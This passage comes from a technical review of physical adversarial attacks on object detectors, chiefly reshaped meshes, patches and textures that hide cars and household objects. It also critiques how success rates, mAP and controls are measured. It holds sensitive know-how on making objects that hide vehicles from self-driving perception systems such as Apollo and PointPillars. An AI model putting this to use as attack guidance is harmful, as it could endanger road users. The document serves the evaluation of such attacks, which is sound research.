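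The simplest way to enforce such a limit is clipping, which moves any vertex that has crossed the boundary back to it after each step. Tu and colleagues avoid clipping because it conflicts with momentum. Adam follows a running average of the gradients, usually with a weight of 0.9 on the previous average and 0.1 on the new gradient. Suppose a vertex sits at the limit with an average of 1 pointing outwards, and the gradient then reverses to −1. The average falls to 0.8, then 0.62, then 0.46, and turns negative only at the seventh step. Until then, the program keeps pushing the vertex outwards and clipping it back, although the gradient already points inwards.

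Their alternative is to build the limit into the parameters. The optimiser adjusts a number u that can take any value, and the program calculates the vertex's distance from the centre along each axis as

distance = b × 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

where b is the limit. For a limit of 0.7 metres, u = 0 gives 0.35 metres, u = 2 gives 0.62 and u = 4 gives 0.69. No value of u reaches 0.7, so there is nothing to clip. Each vertex also has to stay on its own side of the centre. The method has a cost of its own, because a vertex near the limit hardly responds to changes in u: at u = 4, the same change moves it about 14 times less than at u = 0.

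An attack can still work with clipping. Abdelfattah and colleagues combine clipping with Adam to keep their roof objects within 80 × 80 × 80 cm for Frustum-PointNet and 120 × 120 × 80 cm for EPNet, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data. The objects, which also have optimised colours, hid more than half of the cars that each detector had previously found. Building in the limits makes optimisation more convenient, but the genetic algorithm of Tu and colleagues works without it.

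When the mesh has to keep looking like a particular object, the attacker has to limit how far the vertices move from their original positions, because a limit on overall size is of little use. Tu and colleagues limit vertex movement this way for the furniture and sports equipment they place on car roofs. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* uses a smoothness penalty, which it calls a realizability loss, to help with both printing and stealth. It also sets a hard limit on how much a traffic cone or similar object can deform, solely for stealth.

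### Choosing λ

No theory determines the right value of λ. Tu and colleagues set it to 0.001, and Abdelfattah and colleagues choose it by trial. Cao and colleagues find 0.003 by binary search. Xiao and colleagues also use binary search, with 5 rounds of 1,000 optimisation steps each.

In a search of this kind, the attacker usually runs the whole optimisation with one value of λ. If the detector misses the target, the attacker tries a higher value in the next round to get a smoother mesh, and otherwise tries a lower one. Each round halves the remaining range, so five rounds take 5,000 steps and narrow it to a thirty-second of its original width. The attack succeeds if any of the five rounds hides the target.

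Values of λ from different papers are not comparable because they depend on the units of length, the number of vertices and the disappearance loss. Tu and colleagues' sum grows with the number of proposals, so the same λ matters less for a car with 50 proposals than for one with 3.

A rough calculation suggests that their shape penalty is weak while the detector still detects the car. Suppose lengths are in metres and each of the 162 vertices lies 10 cm from the centre of its neighbours, which would make a very rough surface. The penalty is then 162 × 0.1² = 1.62, and multiplying by λ reduces it to 0.0016, compared with a disappearance loss of 2.37 in the example above. Until the disappearance loss is close to zero, the size limits probably constrain the shape more than the penalty does. The penalty still matters for parts of the mesh that no laser beam hits, because moving those vertices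 does not affect the detector, so only the penalty determines where they go.

### Smooth, small, printable and unnoticed

Papers use "plausible" and "realistic" for four different properties, and a mesh can have one without the others.

A smooth change can still be large. Shifting the whole mesh adds nothing to either Laplacian loss, and a large, gentle bulge can add less than a tiny spike. Xiao and colleagues report very small average "distances" between the original and altered meshes in their classifier experiments, but for changes of shape they calculate this distance with their Laplacian loss. The small values therefore mean that neighbouring vertices moved together, but they may still have moved far.

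Limiting how far each vertex can move does not by itself keep the surface smooth. If neighbouring vertices on a fine mesh move in opposite directions, even by a fraction of a millimetre, the surface becomes grainy.

The search method also affects how smooth the mesh looks. Cao and colleagues ran a gradient attack and an evolutionary search that adds random noise to every vertex, using the same shape penalty for both. They judged by eye that the gradient attack produced smoother objects.

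A 3D printer needs a closed surface with a clear inside and outside. Hull and colleagues list two common faults in altered meshes: surfaces that pass through themselves, and *non-manifold* geometry, such as an edge where three triangles meet. Moving vertices cannot create such an edge, because the list of triangles stays the same, but it can easily push one part of a surface through another. Neither Laplacian loss detects this, since each compares a vertex only with its neighbours. A rabbit's ear could bend smoothly into its back while both losses stay low. Hull and colleagues also mention the *Chamfer distance*, which adds up how far each point of one shape is from the nearest point of the other. It increases when the whole mesh shifts, but it doesn't detect collisions either. Some attackers therefore rebuild the surface before printing.

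Even a flawless mesh may lose its effect when printed. Many desktop printers build objects from layers 0.1 to 0.3 mm thick, about the size of the smallest movements that change the shading of a fine mesh. The ridges between layers could hide such changes or replace them with shading of their own. Xiao and colleagues tested their meshes only in renderers, so their results don't show whether the effect survives printing. Tu and colleagues say that an attacker can print their roof object, but they also tested it only in simulation. Cao and colleagues printed their object and scanned it from a moving car, which is much better evidence.

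No term in the loss measures whether people notice the change, so finding out requires experiments with people. Xiao and colleagues ran a user study, but they asked participants which of two classes an object belonged to. This doesn't show whether participants noticed the change, because someone can recognise a dented aeroplane as an aeroplane and still see the dents.

Some attackers only try to avoid suspicion, not to go unnoticed. Eykholt and colleagues designed changes that people can see but may take for graffiti. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* makes its altered cones and barriers look worn or broken, as they often do on real roads, and leaves their colour alone because a strange pattern would attract attention. Luggage on a car roof can look even less ordinary, because other drivers who see a strange lump there have little reason to think it is meant to deceive a detector.

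## How a missed detection is measured

The simplest evidence for an attack is a pair of images like those of the desk scene, where the detector draws a box around the target object when the mesh is pristine but not when it is reshaped. Xiao and colleagues present their detector experiments this way and give success rates only for their attacks on classifiers. One such pair shows that the attack can work, but not how often it works or how far the detector's confidence fell. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, for example, the box disappears whether the score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 or to 0.01.

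Researchers measure how often an attack works by running the detector on many frames and counting the misses. The result depends on which frames they include and what they accept as a detection, and papers differ on both.

### Three success rates from the same frames

Suppose a target object appears in 100 frames. With nothing added to the scene, the detector finds it in 80 of them. With the pristine mesh next to the target, the detector finds it in 60 of those 80, and with the reshaped mesh in 20 of those 60. A paper could report any of the following figures as the attack success rate:

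| Frames included | Misses with the reshaped mesh | Success rate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 80% | How often does the detector miss the target when the reshaped mesh is there? |
| The 80 with a detection when nothing is added | 60 | 75% | How often does adding the reshaped mesh hide a target that the detector would otherwise find? |
| The 60 with a detection next to the pristine mesh | 40 | 67% | How often does the change of shape hide the target? |

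The 80% includes 20 frames in which the detector would have missed the target anyway. It is a fair measure of how unreliable the detector is in that scene, but a useless attack would still score 20%. The 75% leaves those frames out but still counts the 20 frames in which the pristine mesh alone made the detector miss the target. By the same calculation, the pristine mesh scores 25%. The 67% leaves out both sets of frames, so it is the right evidence for a claim that reshaping a mesh hides objects. An attacker may care more about the 75%, since he can choose whether to place a mesh at all.

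Tu and colleagues use the second baseline, counting a vehicle as hidden if the detector finds it originally and misses it after the attack. For ordinary objects on a car's roof, they also report how often the unaltered object hides the car. An unaltered couch hid 23.3% of the cars, and a reshaped one hid 68.6%. If the reshaped couch hid every car that the unaltered one did, reshaping it hid another 45.3% of the cars, which is 59% of the 76.7% that the unaltered couch did not hide.

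In real tests, a reshaped mesh can also lead the detector to find a target it had missed before. If, in the example, 5 of the 20 detections after reshaping were new, the detector would have lost 65 of its original 80 detections, or 81%, although the total number of detections would still have fallen by 75%.

The choice of baseline matters less when the effect is large. When Cao and colleagues drove past their 3D-printed object, Apollo missed it in all 36 frames. Apollo detected the control, a plain box, in 12 of 18 frames, so it missed the box a third of the time without any attack. That miss rate is far too low to explain 36 misses out of 36. But successive frames from a moving car look much alike, so the 36 frames are weaker evidence than 36 separate drives would be.

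"Attack success rate" can also refer to the opposite of hiding an object. The survey *Navigating Threats* illustrates the term with attacks that make a fake obstacle appear. These attacks succeed when the detector reports the obstacle with enough confidence.

### What counts as a detection

Every success rate depends on the confidence threshold. If a reshaped mesh lowers the target's score to 0.45 in every frame, the attack succeeds in 100% of frames at a threshold of 0.5 and in none at 0.4.

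The IoU threshold matters just as much. Tu and colleagues use 0.7 and acknowledge that their success rate depends on this choice, so they also plot *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector finds, against the threshold.

Suppose that after an attack, 3 of 10 cars have no box, 4 have a box with an IoU of 0.6, and 3 have a box with an IoU of 0.8. Recall is 70% at a threshold of 0.5 and 30% at 0.7. If the detector found all ten cars before the attack, the attack's success rate at 0.7 is 70%, although only three cars have no box. The curve of recall against IoU threshold distinguishes missing boxes from displaced ones, because a missing box lowers recall at every threshold, while a displaced box lowers it only at stricter ones. For the density version of PIXOR, Tu and colleagues' attack clearly lowers the curve, while an unshaped sphere of the same size has little effect.

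A detection with the wrong class can also count as a miss. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors overlook objects, lists four ways a detector can fail on a real object. It can produce a good box with the wrong class, a bad box with the right class, a bad box with the wrong class, or nothing that corresponds to the object. Only in the last case is the object missing from the detector's output. Apollo misclassified one of Cao and colleagues' meshes as a pedestrian, but a car that brakes for pedestrians would still brake for it.

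Displaced boxes are hard to interpret because they may be by-products of a partly successful attempt to remove the object. *What's in the Black Box?* attributes most localisation errors to the part of the detector that assigns classes. This can happen when the detector draws a well-placed box but scores it too low, so that a worse box survives. An attack that lowers scores could have the same result.

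In their survey *RenderBender*, Hull and colleagues define "misdetection" even more broadly, to include duplicate boxes and boxes around empty background as well as missing objects and badly placed boxes. By their count, the attacks in 17 of 24 papers cause misdetections, but this figure is a poor guide to how many of those attacks make objects disappear.

### Mean average precision

Detection research usually reports *mean average precision* (mAP), which does not require a single confidence threshold. To compute it, software sorts all boxes of a class from highest to lowest score. After each box, it calculates the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall so far. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, defines mAP as the area under the curve of precision against recall at a fixed IoU threshold, averaged over all classes. mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold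 of 0.5.

If the detector draws no false boxes in the 100-frame example, its precision stays at 1 up to its final recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve equals that recall. The mAP@50 is then 0.80 with nothing added, 0.60 with the pristine mesh and 0.20 with the reshaped mesh.

In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) prefer mAP@50 to the usual success rate, which is the share of frames in which the detector no longer finds the target. They object that the success rate assumes the detector always finds the unaltered object. In fog or from a difficult angle it often does not, and the attack is then credited with misses it did not cause. They argue that mAP@50 remains meaningful when detection is imperfect even without an attack.

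The objection is sound, but changing the measure solves only part of the problem. An mAP@50 of 0.20 under attack is a large drop if the detector scored 0.80 on the unaltered scene, but no drop at all if it already scored 0.20. Both values therefore have to be reported. A success rate like Tu and colleagues' would also work if the detector's performance on the unaltered scene were reported with it.

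mAP@50 has blind spots of its own. It depends on the order of the scores and hardly at all on their size. If every score for the target falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and no false box ranks higher, mAP@50 stays at 1.00, yet a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 no longer reacts to the object. Researchers can avoid this by discarding weak boxes first, as Cheng and colleagues do with a cut-off of 0.4 in their driving simulations, but the result then depends on a confidence threshold again.

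False boxes also lower mAP@50, even when the detector misses nothing. If it finds the car in all 100 frames but also draws 100 false "car" boxes with higher scores, the usual calculation gives about 0.5. *TIDE* makes the general point that error types become "intertwined" in mAP, so one cannot tell from mAP alone which type changed.

Cheng and colleagues turn mAP back into an attack success rate:

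attack success rate = (mAP before − mAP after) / mAP before

In the example of 100 frames this gives 75%. A car can count as missed even if the detector still draws a box around it, so a rate of 40% does not mean that 40% of cars have disappeared. Cheng and colleagues calculate the rate at an IoU threshold of 0.7, once for full 3D boxes and once for boxes seen from above. The two rates can differ a lot when the mesh sits on a car's roof. Suppose the car is 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and the detector draws a box 20 cm too far forward and, because it includes the mesh, 50 cm too tall. The IoU is 0.90 from above but 0.69 in 3D, which counts as a miss.

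Their results for PointPillars, a LiDAR detector that sorts laser points into vertical columns, fit this explanation:

| Object on the roof | Fall in 3D mAP | Fall in mAP from above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sphere | 26.3% | 7.1% |
| Mesh optimised only to displace boxes | 42.9% | 15.6% |
| Mesh optimised to lower scores | 46.5% | 25.5% |

When detections are measured in 3D, displacing the boxes looks almost as effective as lowering their scores, and more than half of the effect comes from simply having a sphere on the roof. Tu and colleagues measure only from above, so they don't count a box that is merely too tall as a success.

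None of these measures accounts for the order of frames. A detector that misses a car in every other frame and one that misses it in the first 50 of 100 frames both have a recall of 50%. At 10 frames per second, the second detector misses the car for five seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres. The first would probably cause less trouble, because driving software usually tracks objects from frame to frame and can bridge short gaps.

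The survey *Navigating Threats* describes the *collision rate*, the number of collisions divided by the number of trials. This measure is closer to what matters on the road, but it takes many trials to estimate precisely. The survey's example uses 10 trials, and 7 collisions in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

### Rendering the attack inside the scene

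A measurement can also go wrong before the image reaches the detector. Unreal Engine, the game engine behind CARLA, does not compute gradients, so many researchers optimise a pattern elsewhere, render the scene with a plain green area on the object, and paste the pattern over that area afterwards. The pasted pattern does not darken at dusk or blur in fog, and an error of a few pixels can change its appearance from one frame to the next. Phute and colleagues argue in *ALLUDE* that pasting the pattern this way makes attacks look stronger than they are.

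*Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a way around the problem, a program called UNDREAM. For every frame, UNDREAM copies the camera and object positions from Unreal Engine into Mitsuba, the differentiable renderer. Unreal Engine then renders the frames, the detector processes them, and UNDREAM calculates the loss. Mitsuba passes the gradient back to the object's texture, and UNDREAM puts the updated texture on the object in Unreal Engine before the next round. The detector therefore always receives an image in which the scene's own light falls on the texture.

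The gradient is only approximate, because Mitsuba does not reproduce Unreal Engine's weather. The attack still worked in the scenes the team tried. With the largest permitted change, two optimisation methods lowered the mAP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 100 to 14.3 and 15.8. These values are from the paper's results table, but its text gives 6.9.

UNDREAM changes textures rather than shapes, but pasting also limits tests of reshaped meshes. In their outdoor test, Xiao and colleagues render a mesh onto a photograph. They estimate the photograph's lighting so that they can shade the mesh to match, but the mesh cannot cast a shadow on the real objects around it.

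### A test with changing weather and cameras

ALLUDE, the successor to UNDREAM, also covers only textures, so its results are evidence about measurement and do not show how well shape attacks work. It offers 10 objects (each in its own scene), 9 weather and lighting conditions, 5 camera paths, 4 optimisation methods and 3 detectors, which make 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues tested 100 of these and optimised a new texture for each. They chose the 100 with *Latin hypercube sampling*, which uses every option about equally often.

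In 14 of the 100 combinations, six of which involved a bench, the detector did not find the unaltered object at all. The researchers excluded these cases and called an attack successful if it brought mAP@50 below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the remaining 86 combinations, or 46.5%. Counting the 14 excluded cases as successes would have given a success rate of 54% over all 100 combinations. If success instead means lowering mAP@50 by at least 0.10, the rate for the 86 combinations is 72.1%.

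The 0.5 limit brings back some of the difficulty that mAP@50 was supposed to remove. If the detector scored 0.45 on an unaltered object, a texture with no effect would count as a success. Requiring the score to fall by 0.10 avoids this problem.

### Why the unaltered scene is not enough of a control

In a second experiment, the team put fixed textures on a car, an Audi e-tron, and did not re-optimise them for new conditions. CAMOU, RAUCA and FCA are published camouflage patterns. The last row shows the team's own texture, which they optimised for DETR at noon with a fixed, elevated camera. The values are DETR's mAP@50, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The first four columns use the elevated camera, and the last two use a moving camera at noon.

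| Texture | Noon | Dusk | Night | Heavy fog | Flyover | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ALLUDE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

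Compared with the original paint, every camouflage pattern works perfectly at night, but random noise works just as well, so the night results are no evidence that any of the designs is good. At noon, random noise has no effect, and only RAUCA and the team's own texture hide the car. In heavy fog, CAMOU does worse than random noise.

The same problem arises with meshes. Cheng and colleagues tested their roof objects on SECOND, another LiDAR detector, in scans from the CARLA simulator. A plain sphere lowered bird's-eye-view mAP by 43.9%, and one of their optimised meshes lowered it by 43.0%. Without the sphere as a control, the mesh would have looked like a strong attack. On real road scans with the detector PV-RCNN, a mesh they made with Tu and colleagues' method did worse than the sphere (2.3% against 6.5%).

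A control object can account for more of the fall in detection under some conditions than under others. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulated scenarios, a car cuts into the lane ahead. On clean scans, PointPillars had an mAP of 0.61 for the car alone, 0.58 with the control sphere on its roof and 0.33 with an optimised mesh, so the sphere accounted for about a tenth of the fall. When the researchers added random noise to the scans, the values were 0.73, 0.41 and 0.19, and the sphere accounted for more than half.

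The exact counterpart of a random texture would be a mesh whose vertices have moved by the same distances as the optimised mesh's, but in random directions. A plain sphere or an unaltered rabbit is a less exact comparison. If the randomly deformed mesh hid the target as often as the optimised one, the optimisation would be pointless.

Both teams took their *ground truth*, the boxes they treat as correct, from the detector's own output. Cheng and colleagues had no ready-made boxes for the CARLA scans, so they ran the detector on the clean scans and kept the boxes that matched the points labeled as cars. Their calculation therefore leaves out cars that the detector misses without an attack, much as Tu and colleagues' success rate does. Phute and colleagues use the detector's output for the unaltered car in each frame. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.89 for the original paint in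 the flyover, since a detector compared with its own output should score 1.00.

### How much the camera's movement matters

Phute and colleagues conclude from their 100 combinations that attacks get harder as the camera's path gets more complex. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with the fixed elevated camera, 65% in a tight orbit around the object, 45% in a wide orbit, 41% with a fixed camera in front and 20% in a flyover. These results do not fully support the conclusion, because attacks succeeded less often with the fixed frontal camera than with either orbit.

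The 78% also rests on very few cases. If each camera path had 20 of the 100 combinations, as balanced sampling implies, the only whole numbers that fit both the percentages and the total of 40 successes in 86 are 7 of 9, 13 of 20, 9 of 20, 7 of 17 and 4 of 20. Of the 14 excluded cases, 11 would then have come from the fixed elevated camera. Counting those 11 as failures would reduce its success rate to 35%, below the rates for both orbits, and counting them as successes would raise it to 90%.

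The fixed textures on the Audi are better evidence that an attack can fail once the camera moves. The team's own pattern hid the car completely from the elevated viewpoint it was optimised for. With the fixed frontal camera, it still lowered mAP@50 to 0.33, compared with 0.96 for random noise. With moving cameras, the pattern left mAP@50 between 0.76 and 0.95, and random noise worked at least as well on all three paths.

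## Hiding an object by reshaping another object near it

Xiao and colleagues used a reshaped rabbit to hide other objects from YOLOv3 in three scenes: the desk scene, an outdoor photograph, and a more realistic synthetic room. All of the results are pictures of single scenes, without success rates.

### A desk, a dog and a bicycle

For the desk scene, the researchers made four altered versions of the rabbit, two changed only in shape and two only in colour. One version of each kind stops the detector from detecting the table, and the other stops it from detecting anything in the picture.

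For the outdoor scene, Xiao and colleagues rendered the rabbit mesh into a real photograph of a dog and a bicycle and changed only the rabbit's shape. One reshaped rabbit hides the dog from the detector, and another hides the bicycle. For each case, they include a control picture with the original rabbit.

In both scenes, only the pixels that show the rabbit before or after the change can be the cause, because the renderer computes no shadows and the dog and the bicycle are part of a fixed photograph.

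### From a simple renderer to Mitsuba

In the realistic room, the target object is the leftmost chair. Here the researchers tested whether a shape optimised in their simple renderer still works in Mitsuba when the camera position and lighting are unknown. They started with a finished Mitsuba picture I′ of the room with the pristine rabbit S, and with a mask M that marks the rabbit's pixels. The attack has four steps:

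1. Estimate the camera. Adjust the camera parameters P until the rabbit's rendered outline matches the mask, which means minimising |R_mask(S; P) − M|².
2. Estimate the lighting. Keep the estimated camera P̂ and adjust five directional lamps and an ambient light until the rendered rabbit resembles the one in the picture. The quantity to minimise is |M ∘ (R(S; P̂, L) − I′)|², where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, so that only the rabbit's pixels count.
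3. Optimise the shape in the simple renderer until YOLOv3 misses the chair by a clear margin. Add small random changes to the estimated camera and lighting along the way.
4. Put the reshaped rabbit into the original scene, render it in Mitsuba with the true camera and lighting, and run YOLOv3 again.

The lighting estimate cannot be exact, because the simple renderer applies the same lamps to the whole rabbit. In Mitsuba, nearby surfaces block and reflect some of the light, so the lighting varies across the rabbit. The random changes in the third step compensate for this, because a shape that works under only one exact lighting does badly when the lighting shifts slightly.

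YOLOv3 no longer detects the chair in either renderer's image when the rabbit near it is reshaped. Each renderer also has a control image with the unmodified rabbit.

Mitsuba computes shadows and interreflection, so reshaping the rabbit can also change the image outside the rabbit. The Mitsuba result alone therefore does not show that the rabbit's own pixels hide the chair. The result in the simple renderer is better evidence of this.

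### What seven successes can establish

The three scenes contain seven successful attacks, five of which change the rabbit's shape. Xiao and colleagues do not say how many scenes, rabbit positions or targets they tried. They say they picked the example pictures for their classifier attacks at random, but they do not say this about the detection scenes. Even if the five shape attacks were a random sample, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate of just under 50%.

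The researchers also show each attack from only one camera position and against only one detector, so the scenes leave out most of what would vary in practice.

### The percentages come from classifiers

The success rates in *MeshAdv* are for attacks on two image classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3. These attacks reshape the target object itself, so they provide no evidence on whether reshaping a nearby object can hide the target.

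The researchers ran 3,024 attacks on each classifier, using seven classes of object, 72 combinations of camera and lighting for each class, and six wrong labels for each combination. Changing an object's shape produced the intended wrong label at least 98.6% of the time, even for the labels that were hardest to reach.

The attack was much weaker on Mitsuba renders of the same meshes with the same camera and lighting. DenseNet gave a wrong label in 59.8% of cases and Inception-v3 in 60.9%, but the classifiers rarely gave the label the attacker wanted. Inception-v3's error rate ranged from 32.1% for meshes meant to pass as chairs to 83.3% for meshes meant to pass as bicycles.

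Some of these errors may not be caused by the attack. The team checked that both classifiers recognised every pristine mesh, but only in the simple renderer, and they give no error rate for pristine meshes in Mitsuba. If a classifier already got 10% of those wrong, part of the 60% would be due to the change of renderer.

The 60% figure is also weak evidence about the chair scene, for which the researchers added random variation during the optimisation. They tried the same four steps on a classifier only once, with an airliner that the classifier then labelled a hammerhead shark.

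The table gives the full results for camera angles that were not part of the optimisation, as the share of new views in which the classifier gave the intended wrong label:

| Range of camera angles | 5 views optimised | 10 views optimised | 15 views optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| 35 degrees | 45% | 58% | 74% |
| 60 degrees | 28% | 38% | 48% |

Adding views helps but does not fully make up for a wider range. Five evenly spaced views across 15 degrees are about 4 degrees apart, as are 15 views across 60 degrees, but the success rate is 67% in the narrow range and 48% in the wide one. Apparently, it is hard to find a single shape that works from many different views, however closely they are spaced. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with a detector, so it is unknown how far the camera could move before the detector found the desk or the dog again.

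The user study was also about the classifier attacks. Participants saw each altered object for two seconds and picked its true class over the attacker's in 99.29% of trials. The team reports 3,820 answers from 49 people, with a limit of 50 trials each. These numbers are inconsistent, since 49 people could give at most 2,450 answers under that limit.

None of the participants saw the rabbit scenes. The statement that the changes to the rabbit are barely noticeable is the researchers' own judgement.

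### Why a neighbour can matter at all

A detector such as YOLOv3 processes the desk together with the rest of the picture, in one pass through a stack of layers. Most layers calculate each value from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 positions. The region of the picture that can influence a value is its *receptive field*, which grows with every such layer.

YOLOv3 can reduce a picture 416 pixels wide to a grid of 13 cells, so neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. Each further 3-by-3 layer applied to this grid widens the receptive field by one cell on each side, or 64 pixels, so seven layers widen it by 448 pixels, more than the width of the picture. The score for a box around the desk can therefore depend on pixels anywhere in the picture.

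*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this design with R-CNN, an older detector that runs its network separately on each proposed region. R-CNN therefore does not use the region's surroundings, but it is much slower and less accurate.

A detector trained on many pictures can learn to use an object's surroundings. For example, a few dark pixels are more likely to be a chair leg beneath a table than in the sky. The attacker does not need to exploit such sensible expectations, as long as the detector mixes values calculated from the rabbit with values calculated from the desk, and some pattern on the rabbit lowers the desk's score.

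### Patches that do not touch the target

The best evidence that an object's surroundings can affect its detection comes from flat, coloured patches. Attacking a detector with a patch is much easier than doing so by reshaping a mesh, because the attacker can choose the colour of every pixel.

Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the top left corner of the picture, covering less than 6% of its area. They used only pictures in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the patch, and they ignored false boxes on the patch itself so that these could not lower the detector's result.

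The detector's mAP was 76.04% without a patch and between 75.93% and 76.33% with a white patch, random noise or a patch with out-of-context content. A patch optimised for the individual picture reduced it to 55.42%. Since the controls had almost no effect, the drop is due to the optimised pattern and not to the presence of a patch in the corner.

The researchers also optimised one patch per class on half of the pictures and tested it on the other half. The mAP fell from 76.85% to 56.24%, about as much as with individual patches. In street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, such a patch reduced the average precision for cars from 59.0% to 31.8% and for people from 51.7% to 34.2%. Cars and people rarely overlap the top left corner of these pictures.

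To test the cause directly, Saha and colleagues built a version of YOLOv2 in which every layer after the 16th calculates each value from a single position instead of a window, so information cannot spread sideways in those layers. A patch optimised against this version had no effect, with an mAP of 59.55% before the attack and 59.57% after. However, this version was much worse than the normal detector on ordinary pictures, and only about three points better under attack.

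The average hides large differences between classes. The table gives the average precision for the two classes that suffered most and for the four kinds of object that Xiao and colleagues hid with the rabbit:

| Class | No patch | Optimised patch | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 83.30% | 47.96% | 35.34 |
| Aeroplane | 75.05% | 40.89% | 34.16 |
| Dog | 85.35% | 62.90% | 22.45 |
| Chair | 64.40% | 54.33% | 10.07 |
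| Bicycle | 81.02% | 71.51% | 9.51 |
| Dining table | 76.32% | 71.27% | 5.05 |

Dining tables, bicycles and chairs are the three least affected of the 20 classes. A patch in the corner that could use any colours rarely made YOLOv2 miss a table, yet a slightly altered rabbit made YOLOv3 miss one. The comparison is loose because the detector versions differ, but it suggests that the rabbit's position on the desk contributed a good deal to the result, and that the same rabbit in a far corner of the room would probably have failed.

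Tests on YOLOv3 itself also show that distance matters. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, optimised a patch to make YOLOv3 miss everything in the picture, then printed it on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. The patch suppressed detections of objects it did not overlap, including moving ones, but it had less influence on objects further away. When it was at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and it failed against objects that YOLOv3 detected with enough confidence.

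In a test on the COCO photo collection, Lee and Kolter's patch reduced YOLOv3's mAP@50 from 55.4% to 13.8%. This drop is weaker evidence about context because the patch appeared at random positions and sometimes covered the objects. They also tested DPatch, an older patch design, which left the mAP at 39.6%. They describe DPatch as only slightly better than a random image once its colours are restricted to printable values.

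If we treat DPatch as an ordinary obstacle, covering objects explains at most about 16 of the 42 points lost to the stronger patch. The remaining loss depends on the patch's pattern, and some of it may come from false boxes on the patch, which Lee and Kolter do not mention removing.

### Could the rabbit simply be in the way?

The main alternative to an explanation by context, that the reshaped rabbit covers too much of the desk, is probably wrong. The pristine rabbit stands in the same place and covers almost the same part of the scene, and YOLOv3 still finds the desk, so placing a rabbit there is not enough to hide it. The reshaped rabbit could cover more only if its outline changed. Suppose the outline is 400 pixels long in the picture and moves outwards by one pixel everywhere. The rabbit then covers about 400 more pixels. If the visible part of the desk takes up 20,000 pixels, that is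 2% of it, which is unlikely to matter much by itself.

The attacks that change the rabbit's colour are even better evidence. They leave its outline unchanged, so the rabbit covers no more of the desk than before, but YOLOv3 still misses the desk. In this scene, a change inside the rabbit's outline is enough to hide the desk. The reshaped rabbit probably works in a similar way through its shading, although its outline also changes slightly.

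A combination of covering and context is harder to rule out. Suppose YOLOv3 scores the empty desk at 0.80, the desk with the pristine rabbit at 0.52 and the desk with the reshaped rabbit at 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, only the reshaped rabbit hides the desk, but the rabbit's presence lowers the score by 0.28 and its change of shape by only 0.04. The published pictures of the desk are compatible with such a combination. It is a less likely explanation for the chair in the realistic room, because the researchers continued that optimisation until the attack succeeded with high confidence.

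Ordinary objects can make a detector miss or mislabel other objects in an image. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it into another, without optimising the object or changing any other pixels. When they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room, the detector stopped finding a cup at some of the elephant's positions and a book at others, and at one it labeled a chair as a couch. When they pasted a bear into another picture, the detector reported a kite, a knife and a mobile phone that it had not reported before.

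These examples seem to conflict with the results of Saha and colleagues, whose control patches had almost no effect. Position may explain the difference, since the elephant appeared in many places and the patches stayed in a corner. The measurement may also explain it, since *The Elephant in the Room* presents striking individual cases, while mAP averages over many pictures in which the detections may not have changed.

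Two simple experiments, which Xiao and colleagues do not report, would further distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter could give the reshaped rabbit's shading to a rabbit with the original outline and check whether YOLOv3 still misses the desk. Another option is to move the rabbit away from the desk in small steps, optimise its shape again at each position, and record the desk's score with the original and the reshaped rabbit. If context is responsible, the attack should keep working for some distance after the rabbit leaves the desk's box.

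### Newer tests

*SABER* is the closest recent work to the rabbit scenes. Li and colleagues report that placing their mesh beside a vehicle degrades several multi-camera detectors from various viewpoints and distances, and that the attack also works in physical experiments. Their test is broader than the three rabbit scenes, but it differs from them in ways that matter here.

Li and colleagues optimise the mesh's shape and appearance together, so an overall drop in detection does not measure the effect of shape alone. The colours may cause most of the drop.

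Covering is again a possible explanation, because the mesh can stand in front of the vehicle from some cameras even though it stays outside the vehicle's 3D box. The researchers use SAM2, a program that finds the outlines of objects, to cut away the parts of the mesh that other objects would hide. This makes the pictures more realistic, but it does not stop the mesh from hiding part of the vehicle. An unoptimised control mesh helps to separate the effect of covering from the effect of reshaping, and so does a wider gap between mesh and vehicle, which their method allows.

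Li and colleagues go further than Saha and colleagues in interpreting their result, arguing that the mesh exploits what the detector has learned about which objects occur together. The attack does not require this, because its loss includes a term that directly disturbs the detector's internal bird's-eye-view map, and a pattern could do that without resembling anything the detector has learned to associate with nearby cars. Supporting the stronger claim would require showing that familiar and unfamiliar objects of the same size and colour have different effects.

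In their recent attacks, Cui et al. and Hull et al. change the target object itself, so they do not test whether reshaping a nearby object can hide it.

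## Hiding a vehicle by reshaping an object it carries

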